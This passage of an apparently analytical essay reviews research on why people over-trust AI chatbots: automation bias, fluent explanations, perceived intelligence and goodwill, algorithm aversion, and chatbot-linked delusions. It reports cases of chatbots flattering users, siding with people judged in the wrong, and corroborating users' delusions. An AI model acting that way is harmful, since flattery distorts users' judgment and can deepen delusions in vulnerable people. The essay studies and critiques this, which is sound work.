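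Marcoccia and colleagues cite a similar finding from early research on automation bias. In work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), making people accountable for accuracy reduced commission errors, in which people accept an automated recommendation despite evidence against it. Neither accountability nor ten cents changes a machine's knowledge, so if they reduce the acceptance of wrong advice, some of that acceptance probably came from lack of effort. Inflated belief could still play a part, since higher stakes might lead Sam to open an invoice at a 5% chance of error instead of 30%, without changing his estimate of that chance. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026) in which people who consulted an erring AI became less accurate but more confident, and incentives did not remove the pattern.

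People may also fail to check because checking takes time. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI assistant answered questions about videos and, in the last round, began giving wrong answers without warning. Participants who hadn't watched the relevant part got only about 20% right, yet were nearly as confident as usual. Participants gave 45% of their answers about short videos, and 60% of those about long ones, without having watched the relevant part. They presumably thought equally well of the assistant in both cases, so the difference suggests that they also considered how long watching would take.

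### How well people's own checks work

In the invoice example, a glance is seven times as likely to raise doubts about a wrong total as about a correct one. Real users' checks seem much weaker. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two candidate answers to each question. On a subset of low-confidence questions, they adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. If we treat a rejection as a sign of doubt, participants doubted 39% of the wrong suggestions and 23% of the right ones, a ratio of only 1.7.

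With a check that weak, even Ruth's accurate estimate would not help. When she had a doubt, she would put the chance of an error at about 16%, which is below her threshold, so she would open no invoices. Whether people overrate the AI matters most when they have a fairly good way to spot its mistakes, because without one they can miss nearly all of them even with an accurate opinion of the AI.

Checking an AI's answer against one's own beliefs can make a wrong answer seem more credible than a right one. In the experiment with the fictitious model Theta, Chen and colleagues found that participants agreed with 80% of its wrong answers and 71% of its right ones, although this difference fell just short of statistical significance. When Theta was wrong, participants were also more confident, asked fewer follow-up questions and spent about 63 seconds on each question, compared with 71 when it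 was right. Chen and colleagues suggest that many participants already held the mistaken belief. For example, one question was whether food takes 7 or 30 seconds to reach the stomach. Someone who already assumes the wrong answer, 30 seconds, will trust Theta when it gives that answer and doubt it when it says 7. Such a person agrees with Theta's wrong answer without deferring to Theta, so the 80% overstates how often Theta misled people.

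In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants 30 questions about physics, probability and similar subjects, which were hard enough that people did no better than chance. Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which in most conditions was a language model arguing for whichever answer the researchers had assigned. When participants were not told the correct answers between conversations, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for one that was always right. So the conversations alone did not let people tell a reliable adviser from an unreliable one.

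Jones and colleagues found that true claims had an advantage over false ones only when people were already very confident in their own answers. This fits the other experiments, since people need some knowledge of a subject to notice that an argument about it is wrong. The participants who best resisted persuasion scored high on a questionnaire about how much they enjoy thinking, not one about their opinion of AI.

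### Fluent answers and long explanations

People who can't tell whether an answer is right may judge it by how it reads. *The Decision to Verify* cites a 2025 study by Mayerhofer and others in which people who mainly used a chatbot were confident even when they did badly. Several called the chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". The paper also cites a study in which people answering medical questions with access to AI checked fewer facts and did worse than people without it.

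Explanations can make users more likely to miss an AI's errors. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), Steyvers and colleagues found in experiments with 301 people that longer explanations made users more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. *The Decision to Verify* mentions a similar result for ChatGPT, whose explanations lowered people's accuracy when its answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues found that conversations were substantially more persuasive than bare hints, such as a statement that the correct answer is A. The tactic most closely associated with success was flattery, which is not evidence of how much an adviser knows.

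A long explanation gives readers more to check, including contradictions like those that made people follow Theta less. Chen and colleagues also cite several studies in which expressions of uncertainty reduced reliance. But a wrong explanation can be consistent and sound certain, and then its length only makes it more convincing. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* adds that people may mistake reading a fluent explanation for understanding the subject. They then overestimate their own knowledge as well as the AI's, and may see no need to check the answer because they feel able to judge it themselves.

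*When Readability and Source Retention Diverge* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) separates how well an AI translation reads from how accurate it is. The researchers showed 306 people, almost all native English speakers, a system called TransLingo that supposedly translated English texts into Chinese and back. In fact, the researchers had prepared the outputs in advance. One version, a paraphrase by ChatGPT, was easy to read but dropped much of the content. For the other, a researcher had restored some of the missing content. Participants could compare the output with the original text, which stayed on the screen. Some saw simple stories, and others saw passages from the *Meditations* of Marcus Aurelius.

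| Text and version | Overlap in content words (0 to 1) | Rated quality (1 to 7) | Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) | Trust (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple stories, easy version | 0.38 | 5.27 | 5.81 | 6.70 |
| Simple stories, faithful version | 0.71 | 5.85 | 6.21 | 7.43 |
| *Meditations*, easy version | 0.14 | 5.21 | 5.64 | 6.73 |
| *Meditations*, faithful version | 0.45 | 5.23 | 5.54 | 6.57 |

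People rated the faithful version of the simple stories higher and thought better of the system that produced it. They rated the two versions of the *Meditations* the same, although one kept far more of the original. Having the original in front of them didn't help when they found it hard to read.

There are other possible explanations. Participants may have thought a plain-English Marcus Aurelius was a better translation because it was easier to follow, and a single question about overall quality couldn't reveal this. The simple and difficult texts also differed in genre and age, and there were only two of each. Mao and colleagues collected the data on the easy and faithful versions at different times, so they did not assign people to them at random.

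If their interpretation is right, it also suggests that missing an AI's errors can make people think it knows more. When readers could not see what the system had left out, they thought it just as intelligent and trusted it about as much. People who rate an AI highly could therefore tend to be those who have missed more of its errors, so a correlation between high regard and missed errors would not show which caused the other.

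### Studies of belief and error together

Several of these studies measured both what people thought of the AI and how they responded to its answers, but few tested whether those opinions led people to accept errors.

| Study | Opinion of the AI or adviser | Response to its output |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues | Ratings of intelligence and feeling | Switching to its advice, right or wrong |
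| Colombatto and Fleming | Ratings of confidence, competence and trustworthiness | Switching to its advice, right or wrong |
| Chen and colleagues | Ratings of mental capacities, which a video had raised for some | Agreement with right and wrong answers |
| Mao and colleagues | Ratings of intelligence, agency and trust | Quality ratings of texts that had lost content |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Ratings of trust and human-likeness | Not measured |
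| Jones and colleagues | Ratings of reliability and how often it was wrong | Adoption of true and false answers |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Not measured | Wrong answers and refusals to answer |

None of these studies measured both whether people believed an AI knows everything and how many of its errors they missed, so they provide no direct evidence that believing an AI is omniscient makes ordinary users miss its errors. Colombatto and colleagues have published their data, which include ratings of ChatGPT's capacity for "knowing". Anyone could check whether people who rated it near the top of the scale were worse at rejecting wrong advice, although a high rating for knowing is not the same as a belief in omniscience.

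The experiment by Chen and colleagues comes close to a causal test, because the video that presented models as companions made people credit them with more cognitive capacity. The video did not change how often people agreed with Theta, but it raised the capacity ratings by just half a point or so on a seven-point scale, or roughly nine points out of 100. If the relationship that Colombatto and colleagues found were causal and applied here, that rise would increase switching by only about three percentage points. The margin of error on each group's agreement was about five points, so the experiment could easily have missed such an effect.

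Another experiment by Jones and colleagues gives better evidence that belief matters. In it, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser had been right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always argued against the student's own answer, even when that answer was correct. When its claim was false, it persuaded 96% of the students for whom it had always been right and 71% of those for whom it had been right half the time, though these groups had only 24 and 21 students. With true and false claims combined, the better record clearly made students' confidence move further, but its effect on how many changed their answer could have been due to chance.

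The students with the perfect adviser had good reason to trust it, because it had given four correct answers out of four. They were not attributing a godlike mind to it, but their trust still made them easier to mislead. The instructions also didn't say that the adviser was an AI, which makes it harder to attribute the effect to a special reverence for machines.

Distrusting the adviser only partly protected students from following it. After the last conversation, students whose adviser had been wrong four times out of four rated how often it said incorrect things at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.0 for the adviser that had always been right. Yet 61% of the students with the unreliable adviser had just adopted its answer, compared with about 40% expected by chance. Jones and colleagues had chosen final questions on which students felt unsure, with an average confidence of 21%, so even an adviser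 they distrusted had little confidence to overcome.

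## Whether people believe AI means well, and what follows

Someone can believe that an AI knows a great deal without believing that it is on their side. Researchers who study trust therefore often separate ability from integrity (being honest and principled) and benevolence (having the other person's interests at heart). Questions about populations or film details mainly test trust in ability. Benevolence matters more when someone asks a chatbot whether to apologise to a friend, because they can't check the advice against a known answer.

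### Ability and goodwill

In July 2026, Mao, Shi and colleagues showed 270 American Reddit users a discussion of COVID-19 vaccines with a panel labelled "AI Assistant" that summarised the post (*How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, 2026). On seven-point scales, participants rated the assistant 5.40 on ability, 4.81 on integrity and 4.14 on benevolence. On average, they thought it competent but were barely above neutral on whether it had their interests in mind.

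The researchers then estimated how each kind of trust related to two other ratings, the assistant's intelligence and how much it seemed like a person:

| | Ability | Integrity | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence | 0.651 | 0.493 | 0.364 |
| Seeming like a person | 0.015 | 0.071 | 0.335 |

Each number is the difference in trust, in standard deviations, between people whose rating on the left differs by one standard deviation and whose other rating is the same. People who thought the assistant was more intelligent trusted it more in every way, especially in its ability. Seeing it as more of a person went with greater trust only in its goodwill, as 0.015 and 0.071 are too small to distinguish from zero. The anthropomorphism account would predict this.

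These are correlations from a single survey, so they don't show what causes what. The figure of 0.651 is also less informative than it looks, because respondents rated the assistant's competence on one scale and whether it had the necessary expertise on the other, and these are nearly the same thing. Mao and colleagues did randomly vary whether the panel had one function or three, and whether it explained its output, but neither change reliably raised any kind of trust.

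Experiments that varied a chatbot's manner had similar results. Besides varying warmth and competence, Kadambi and colleagues had 57 other people talk with versions of a chatbot that differed in empathy. People rated versions that showed more understanding of their feelings about half a point higher on trust, on a seven-point scale, than those that showed the least. They found versions that seemed to share their feelings more human, but did not trust them more. However, recognising that someone is upset could look like either skill or kindness, and the trust rating did not distinguish between the two.

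People can also confide in an AI without thinking it cares about them. Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, studied 24 people who used AI for emotional support at least weekly, and all of them mentioned convenience as a reason. The AI's personalised, positive language still seemed to build trust and make it easier to forget they were talking to a machine.

### From intelligence to morality

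According to the orthogonality thesis, an idea from AI safety research, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. If this is right, people can't tell whether an AI means well from how intelligent it is. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) tested whether people reason this way, using nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants in the United Kingdom.

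In one pilot study, 331 people read that experts expected AI either to surpass human intelligence or never to match it. In another, 374 people read about OmegaAI, an imaginary system that had either identified a promising vaccine or written biological nonsense. They then gave ratings from 1 to 7:

| | Future AI, low intelligence | Future AI, high intelligence | OmegaAI, low intelligence | OmegaAI, high intelligence |
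|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | 2.57 | 3.20 | 2.72 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthy | 3.26 | 3.80 | 3.10 | 4.63 |
| Dangerous | 4.05 | 5.08 | 4.39 | 4.07 |

In both studies, people expected the more intelligent AI to be more moral. The OmegaAI result is harder to interpret, as Myers and Everett acknowledge, because a vaccine is useful as well as evidence of intelligence. But even people who had read that AI would surpass human intelligence rated its morality at only 3.20 and expected it to be less moral than the average person, so they were far from believing that it would reliably mean well.

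A more intelligent system might reasonably understand moral rules better, so Myers and Everett then separated moral competence from moral motivation, such as wanting to help people and avoid harming them. They also told participants that "intelligence" meant only the ability to achieve one's goals. In one study, participants rated either OmegaAI or a man called Tom before and after a breakthrough made the AI or the man much more intelligent. Ratings of moral motivation rose by 1.07 standard deviations for the AI and 0.56 for Tom. Trust rose by 1.05 for the AI but did not change significantly for Tom.

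Myers and Everett suggest that one reason may be that people find it easier to imagine a cruel genius than a cruel machine. If so, some of the trust rests on the belief that machines have no ill will, as the machine heuristic suggests, and people need not believe that machines care. The measure of moral motivation might also reflect this belief, because one of its three questions was about being unbiased and impartial.

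Inferring good values from an AI system's intelligence sometimes works. Myers and Everett cite evidence that more capable systems tend to agree more with human moral judgments, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. Someone who relies on the inference could therefore be right about a carefully trained model and badly wrong about an equally capable one without that training.

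These results can be explained without a concept of God. Participants made the same inference about Tom, and when the researchers asked directly how much an increase in intelligence would change someone's morality, the answers for Tom and the AI did not differ. People seem to have a general habit of expecting good qualities to go together. A defender of the divine-template account could say that belief in a wise and good God strengthens this habit, but the studies didn't test that.

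### Trust and fear together

In the study of future AI, participants rated AI as more dangerous than trustworthy whichever forecast they read. Reading the more optimistic forecast about AI's intelligence raised both ratings. This resembles the ambivalence Swan and Halberstadt found towards religious beings, which people see as able to do both great good and great harm. However, average ratings can look ambivalent even if no individual participant is.

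The same average ratings of AI's trustworthiness and danger can come from a group of ambivalent people or from a mix of enthusiasts and alarmists. If everyone rates AI 4 for trustworthiness and 5 for danger, the averages are the same as if half the people give it 6 and 3 and the other half give it 2 and 7. In the divided group, each rating would have a standard deviation of 2. Among those who read that AI would surpass humans, the standard deviations were 1.44 for trust and 1.47 for danger, so opinion was not that sharply divided, although a milder split is possible. Myers and Everett have published their data, so anyone could check whether the people who trusted AI most also feared it least.

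Their final study gives better evidence about individuals, because 365 people said directly how a leap in intelligence would change an AI or Tom. On average, they expected the AI to become both more trustworthy (by 0.78 standard deviations) and more dangerous (by 0.46). If the answers roughly followed a bell curve, about 78% expected more trustworthiness and 68% more danger, so at least 46% expected both. In the earlier before-and-after study, however, ratings of the AI's danger fell slightly, so the result depends on how researchers ask the question.

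Some of the ambivalence therefore seems to exist within individuals. But participants also expected a super-intelligent Tom to become slightly more trustworthy and more dangerous, which doesn't mean they were treating Tom as a god.

### What flattery does

Sycophancy, the flattery that critics found in GPT-4o, can make a chatbot seem well-meaning even when it isn't helping the user. The chatbot may agree with a false statement, or assure someone who has behaved badly that they did the right thing.

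*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the second form in 11 models. It used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. All were posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. On general requests for advice, people endorsed what the asker had done or planned to do 39% of the time, while the models' rate averaged 48% higher (apparently in percentage points, which would make it 87%). The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, which are now old.

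The researchers then tested how such answers affect people. In the most realistic experiment, 800 Americans recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. On seven-point scales, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also had more trust in the chatbot's ability and integrity, and were more inclined to use it again.

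In a real quarrel the participant may have been right, so feeling more in the right is not necessarily a mistake. The other two experiments deal with this problem by having 1,605 people imagine themselves in disputes in which the Reddit community had judged them wrong, and the effects were larger. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read the flattering one.

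None of the experiments included a neutral chatbot, so they can't show whether flattery raises trust or criticism lowers it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) did compare an ordinary chatbot with an objective one and two sycophantic ones. Trust averaged 4.26 for the ordinary version and 3.73 for the objective one, while the sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the ordinary one. Extra flattery therefore seems to add little trust, perhaps because ordinary chatbots already flatter enough, but candour reduces it.

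Flattery worked about equally well whether Cheng and colleagues told participants that the reply came from a person or an AI, although participants trusted the supposed person more. A warm, humanlike tone did not change how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. Flattery had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser was objective, and participants often called the sycophantic chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". Believing that the adviser is impartial therefore seems to matter more than revering AI or having the illusion of talking to a person.

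If people follow flattering advice because they trust the chatbot's integrity, reducing that trust should reduce its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. The banner lowered trust in the chatbot's integrity by 0.18 standard deviations compared with no banner. People's sense that they were right fell by only 0.08, which could easily be due to chance, and their willingness to make amends did not reliably change.

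The title states this result too firmly. The researchers decided in advance to treat effects below 0.15 standard deviations as too small to matter, but by their estimates the warning could have reduced people's sense of being right by up to 0.19 standard deviations, as much as trust fell. It is safer to conclude that a warning has at most a small effect, and that we don't yet know whether lower trust in a chatbot's integrity protects people from its flattery.

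Some users notice when AI flatters them and stop believing its praise. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who could no longer trust ChatGPT's opinion of their work, but users reported a problem with trust in only about 1.3% of the online discussions it covers. Others found the validation comforting, though that comfort may not do them much lasting good. In a three-week study described in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), sycophantic AI consistently made people feel good in the moment, but the researchers saw no increase in intellectual humility or connection to other people, which human support typically brings.

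### An adviser who agrees

In experiments by Epley and colleagues, believers tended to attribute their own opinions to God. Like these believers, a user flattered by a chatbot hears their own view from a source they respect, and may become surer of it. This could matter particularly for moral advice. Zheng and colleagues found that people who pray more also ask chatbots for such advice more often.

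The comparison with God fails because a chatbot actually answers. A believer has to infer what God thinks, so the agreement can come entirely from her. A user who says that ChatGPT agrees with her is usually reporting its answer correctly, though she may overestimate how much that agreement supports her view.

Suppose Nina thinks there is a 50% chance that she was right in a quarrel. She asks a candid friend, who sides with 90% of people who are right and 10% of those who are wrong. If the friend sides with her, the chance that she was right rises to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10) = 90%. Suppose she instead asks a chatbot that also sides with 90% of people who are right, but with 51% of those who are wrong, the rate that Cheng and colleagues found on Reddit posts. Its support raises the chance to only 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.51) = 64%. If Nina thinks the chatbot is as candid as her friend, she will be 90%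 sure that she was right when she should be 64% sure, even if she doesn't think the chatbot has any special knowledge.

Nina can also test the chatbot, which believers can't do with God. She can start a new conversation and describe the quarrel from the other person's point of view. If the answer favors that person too, she should ignore both answers.

The companies that make chatbots also have interests. They train models partly to satisfy users, and Cheng and colleagues argue that they have little reason to remove flattery that makes people come back. In TechRadar's *Why some people are treating ChatGPT like a God* (2025), Singler, the anthropologist who studied talk of being "blessed by the algorithm", similarly attributes spiritual attachment to chatbots to "a combination of design choices and the human tendency to deify". Religious institutions also have interests in what people think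 God wants, but they can't adjust God's replies the way a company can adjust a chatbot's.

### Users who came to see a chatbot as divine

A few users have come to believe that a chatbot was sacred or that it had singled them out. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) describes one who began by discussing mental health and personal problems and came to believe the chatbot was all-knowing, sacred and developing "a unified theory of everything". Another started with career advice and moved on to spirituality and romance, with repeated references to "divinity" and "goddess", then began planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. A third thought the chatbot was building a special AI system for them.

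Doctors have published a few detailed cases. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never had psychosis. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o, partly to check whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned that it could not replace him, but it also wrote that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and told her that she was not crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing that she could communicate with him.

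Her delusions cleared up with antipsychotic medication but returned three months later, after she had stopped taking it, resumed taking stimulants for ADHD and again lost sleep. She was still using ChatGPT heavily, but this time the delusions arose largely without its encouragement, which Pierre and colleagues treat as a reason to doubt that the chatbot was the main cause. They also argue that the chat logs from before her first admission support a causal role, because the logs show the chatbot helping to develop the delusion. A television can feature in someone's delusions too, but it doesn't respond to them as the chatbot did.

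Pierre and colleagues suggest that "deification", regarding chatbots as a superhuman intelligence or godlike entity, might be a risk factor for such episodes of psychosis. They cite findings that people overestimate the accuracy of chatbots' answers, that trust in chatbots depends more on perceived intelligence than on perceived humanity, and that people who know less about AI are more likely to find it magical and want to use it. These findings make the idea plausible, but they concern ordinary users, and none links reverence for AI to psychosis.

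Ms. A's case offers little support for the claim that deifying AI is a risk factor for delusions. Her delusion was about her brother, she had a firm understanding of how language models work, and after leaving hospital she named ChatGPT "Alfred" after Batman's butler. The definition of deification is also too broad, because it includes believing that an AI has superhuman ability, which is true for some tasks. Illness could cause deification rather than the reverse, since someone who is becoming manic may start to see a chatbot as divine. To show that deification is a risk factor, researchers would have to measure people's beliefs about AI before any of them became ill, then see whether those who revered it were more likely to develop delusions than others with similar sleep, drug use and psychiatric history.

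A published reply, *AI literacy is a deflection of responsibility*, objects that focusing on users' beliefs and education shifts responsibility away from the companies that chose the chatbots' design. Users' beliefs and chatbot design can both matter, because a flattering chatbot may be most dangerous to someone who already reveres it. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes a patient who used a chatbot to make sense of a psychedelic experience. The chatbot reframed his symptoms as part of a spiritual awakening, which became a large part of his delusions.

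In theory, a flattering chatbot could mislead even people who feel no reverence for it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a perfectly logical user can become confident in an outlandish belief. Restricting the chatbot to true statements reduces the problem but does not remove it, since the chatbot can still select only the facts that support what the user already suspects. The model shows that such a spiral is possible, but does not estimate how many real cases began that way.

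### How common such cases are

The available figures count reports, so they do not give the risk to a typical user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* cites almost 300 cases documented by the Human Line Project, and at least 14 deaths linked to serious cases. Among 300 million users, 300 cases would be one in a million, but the true number could be many times higher because most affected people may never report it. A link to a death also doesn't establish that the chatbot caused it.

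*Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyses 185 reports, 95 from users themselves and 90 from other people:

| | Users' own reports | Reports by others | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% | 55.1% |
| Grandiose beliefs | 20.0% | 45.6% | 32.4% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% | 30.8% |
| Romantic attachment to the AI | 7.4% | 8.9% | 8.1% |

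Other people may be more likely to report severe cases, and users may not recognise their own delusions, so neither column is clearly more accurate. None of the categories corresponds to believing a chatbot is divine. Someone can think an AI is conscious without thinking it is a god, and grandiose beliefs are often about the believer.

Spiritual use of a chatbot is not in itself a sign of illness, and TechRadar warns against treating every such conversation as a symptom. Singler points out that models trained on religious texts readily adopt religious language when a user steers them towards it. For example, a user who asks ChatGPT to help write a prayer can expect a reverent answer.

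## How trust changes after an AI is seen to fail

Explanations of why people overrate AI differ most in their predictions of how users react when they catch it in a mistake. Users who see the AI as a god would make excuses for it or blame themselves, those who see it as a near-perfect machine would quickly lose trust in it, and those who see it as a person would forgive it if it apologises and does better.

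### What believers make of unanswered prayers

Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner argued in 2010 that people see God as the ultimate moral agent and attribute to God the help and harm that no human seems to have caused. In one of their experiments, participants read about a family picnicking in a valley when the water rises. Participants held God most responsible when the family drowned and the story mentioned no dam worker who could have caused the flood. But believers can hold God responsible for a flood without losing faith, because they may think God had a good reason for it. If people think of AI in this way, they will probably suspect that an AI that gives a wrong answer did so on purpose.

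*Prayers for Sickness* (Dein and Brown, 2024) describes how British evangelicals explained failed prayers in a 2015 survey of 1,700 people. About 49% mentioned at least one case in which divine healing had failed. Some said God had chosen not to heal, others that nobody can know the reason, and others that healing always comes but not always in the expected form. A few thought the people praying might be at fault. One suspected that a church member had died because the prayer effort was "haphazard", with people praying for different things. Only one person analysed these answers, and Dein and Brown don't report how common each explanation was.

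The evangelicals also tended to pray for things that could not visibly fail. While 86% prayed that God would guide the medical staff and 83% prayed for comfort, only 64% prayed for healing. If a patient recovers after an operation, her family can credit God with guiding the surgeon, and if she dies, they can still believe that God comforted her. Someone who revered a chatbot could protect their belief in the same way, by asking it about the meaning of their life rather than about train times, which they could check.

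However, believers do not all excuse failure equally. Hong, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Evidential Vulnerability of Religious Beliefs in the Context of Petitionary Prayers*, asked people how faith would change after prayers about an exam, an illness or a flight. In one international survey, 800 believers predicted this for someone of their own religion, and in another, 600 predicted it for themselves.

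| Group | Another believer's faith after a failed prayer | Their own faith after a failed prayer |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims | Rises very slightly | Rises a little more |
| Christians | Falls | Rises slightly |
| Hindus | Falls | Falls, but by less |

A hundred atheists also predicted how a Christian's faith would change, and they expected failed prayers to weaken it considerably. All these answers are predictions, and believers may have wanted to seem devout, as Hong and colleagues acknowledge. Still, the differences between religions complicate the test for AI. A Hindu who thought of a chatbot as a god might trust it somewhat less after an error, while a Muslim might not. An atheist who thought of it that way might not excuse its errors, since atheists don't seem to expect even believers to excuse failed prayers.

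Believers in every group expected people to keep praying after a failure. If people keep consulting a chatbot after it has been wrong, that therefore fits the divine-template account. But people also keep using weather forecasts after a wrong one, so this behavior alone doesn't show that they see the chatbot as godlike.

### How a formula loses its users

Early research on trust in machines studied much simpler systems than chatbots. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which people at first considered an automated aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

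In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) studied the same reaction in five experiments with 2,367 people. In three of them, participants played an admissions officer and predicted how well business students had done, using information such as test scores and essay quality. In the other two, they predicted how American states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model also made predictions from the same information. Before choosing whether the model's or a human's predictions would determine their bonus, participants saw how accurate the model had been, how accurate the human had been, both or neither.

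The model's forecasts were more accurate than the humans' in every experiment. The humans' errors were 15% to 29% larger in forecasts about students and 90% to 97% larger in forecasts about airlines. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human. The result for people who had seen the model win was uncertain in the smaller airline study but clear when Dietvorst and colleagues repeated it with 1,036 people. They named this reluctance "algorithm aversion".

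They also asked participants how much confidence they had in each forecaster, from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot). The table compares people who had seen neither forecaster's results with people who had seen only the results of the forecaster in question:

| Task and human forecaster | Model, results unseen | Model, results seen | Human, results unseen | Human, results seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, the participant | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
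| Airlines, the participant (smaller study) | 3.40 | 3.34 | 2.85 | 2.90 |
| Airlines, the participant (larger study) | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Students, another person | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

These figures are weaker evidence that people expect near-perfect machines than the experiments' reputation suggests. Average confidence before seeing any results was between 3.04 and 3.75, whereas people who expected near-perfection should have started close to 5. Some loss of confidence was also reasonable, because the model's predictions about students were off by about 23 percentiles on average, but participants were wrong to prefer a human who was even less accurate.

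Most of the experiments compared the model with the participants themselves, so the results partly reflect people's willingness to forgive their own errors. In the only experiment that compared the model with another person, confidence fell by 0.44 points for the model and 0.32 for the person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap was wider among people who had seen both sets of results (0.43 and 0.14). People probably do judge a machine's errors more harshly than another person's, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they judge a machine's errors more harshly than their own.

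Logg and colleagues report that people often prefer an algorithm's advice, which is compatible with algorithm aversion. They note that the best-known evidence for aversion comes from people who had seen the algorithm make mistakes. People might favour the algorithm at first and change their minds when they see it fail.

People may also forgive an AI's failure if they have some control over the result. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported three further studies in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbots offer much more control, because users can rephrase a question, object to an answer or edit the result. Users will therefore probably give up on a chatbot less readily than on a fixed formula, whatever they think of its mind.

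### Who gets the blame

A user who writes the question can also blame herself for the answer. Suppose Leila asks a chatbot when a train arrives, and the time turns out to be wrong. Either the chatbot made a mistake or Leila typed the wrong date, which she does 2% of the time. If she thinks the chatbot gets 10% of such questions wrong, the chance that she is at fault is about

2 / (2 + 10) = 17%

If she thinks it gets only 1% wrong, the chance that the fault is hers rises to 2 / (2 + 1) = 67%. If she thinks it never makes mistakes, she has to conclude that the fault is hers. So a high opinion of the chatbot's accuracy can be enough to make people blame themselves, without any idea of God.

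People do not always lose trust quickly in a near-perfect machine, because they may blame themselves for an error first. If a calculator gives an odd result, most people suspect that they pressed the wrong key. They decide that the calculator is broken, and stop trusting any of its answers, only after they have ruled that out. Participants in the algorithm-aversion experiments could not excuse the model's errors this way, because they did not choose what information it received.

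People who blame themselves when an AI seems to fail are sometimes right. Some of GPT-6 Astra's answers looked wrong to physicists because the physicists had made errors themselves. As AI improves, more of the mistakes people think they have found will be their own, so researchers can't treat every excuse people make for an AI as a sign of reverence.

### Users who caught ChatGPT in a mistake

In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people in the United Kingdom and the United States who had received false or misleading answers from ChatGPT. The researchers call such answers "deceptive" without meaning that ChatGPT intended to mislead anyone. After receiving these answers, 54.1% of respondents kept using ChatGPT as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped.

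These figures may overstate how forgiving users are. Everyone surveyed had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, so the survey missed people who had given up on it earlier. The most common complaint, from 53.6% of respondents, was that answers were too simple, which is a weak reason to abandon a tool. Only 16.4% reported made-up stories. The survey also measured use, and people can keep using a chatbot while trusting it less.

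When asked who was responsible for misleading answers, about 50% of respondents chose ChatGPT's designers, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose users. If most people treated ChatGPT as a god, we would expect more of them to blame users. Blaming the designers is how people usually respond to a faulty product. But the question was about responsibility in general, so a respondent could blame the designers and still think her own careless wording had caused a particular mistake.

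Zhan and colleagues then interviewed 12 of the respondents in early 2024. Nine said that ChatGPT does not deceive people intentionally, since it has no consciousness. One of them, a robotics engineer, said of its false answers, "I take it as incompetence." By contrast, people who explain a flood by God's will attribute it to an intention.

Four interviewees thought that users shared some responsibility. A chef said, "Nothing wrong with the machine. It's my lack of knowledge". She was the only interviewee who thought that ChatGPT got its information solely from what users typed, and she seems to have blamed herself because she thought it knew too little without her help. Her remark resembles a believer blaming herself for an unanswered prayer, but those believers often suspect a moral or spiritual failing, such as sin, insincerity or a lack of faith, while the chef criticized her own skill.

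Eight of the 12 interviewees used ChatGPT less for the task on which it had failed. Four of these eight said they had come to trust it less, two said their trust had grown over their time using it, and two said it had stayed about the same. So people can stop using a chatbot for one task without trusting it less overall. One interviewee described avoiding tasks "where it's not doing great". This is a sensible way to treat a system with uneven abilities, and it doesn't closely match either a believer's excuses or a general loss of trust in machines.

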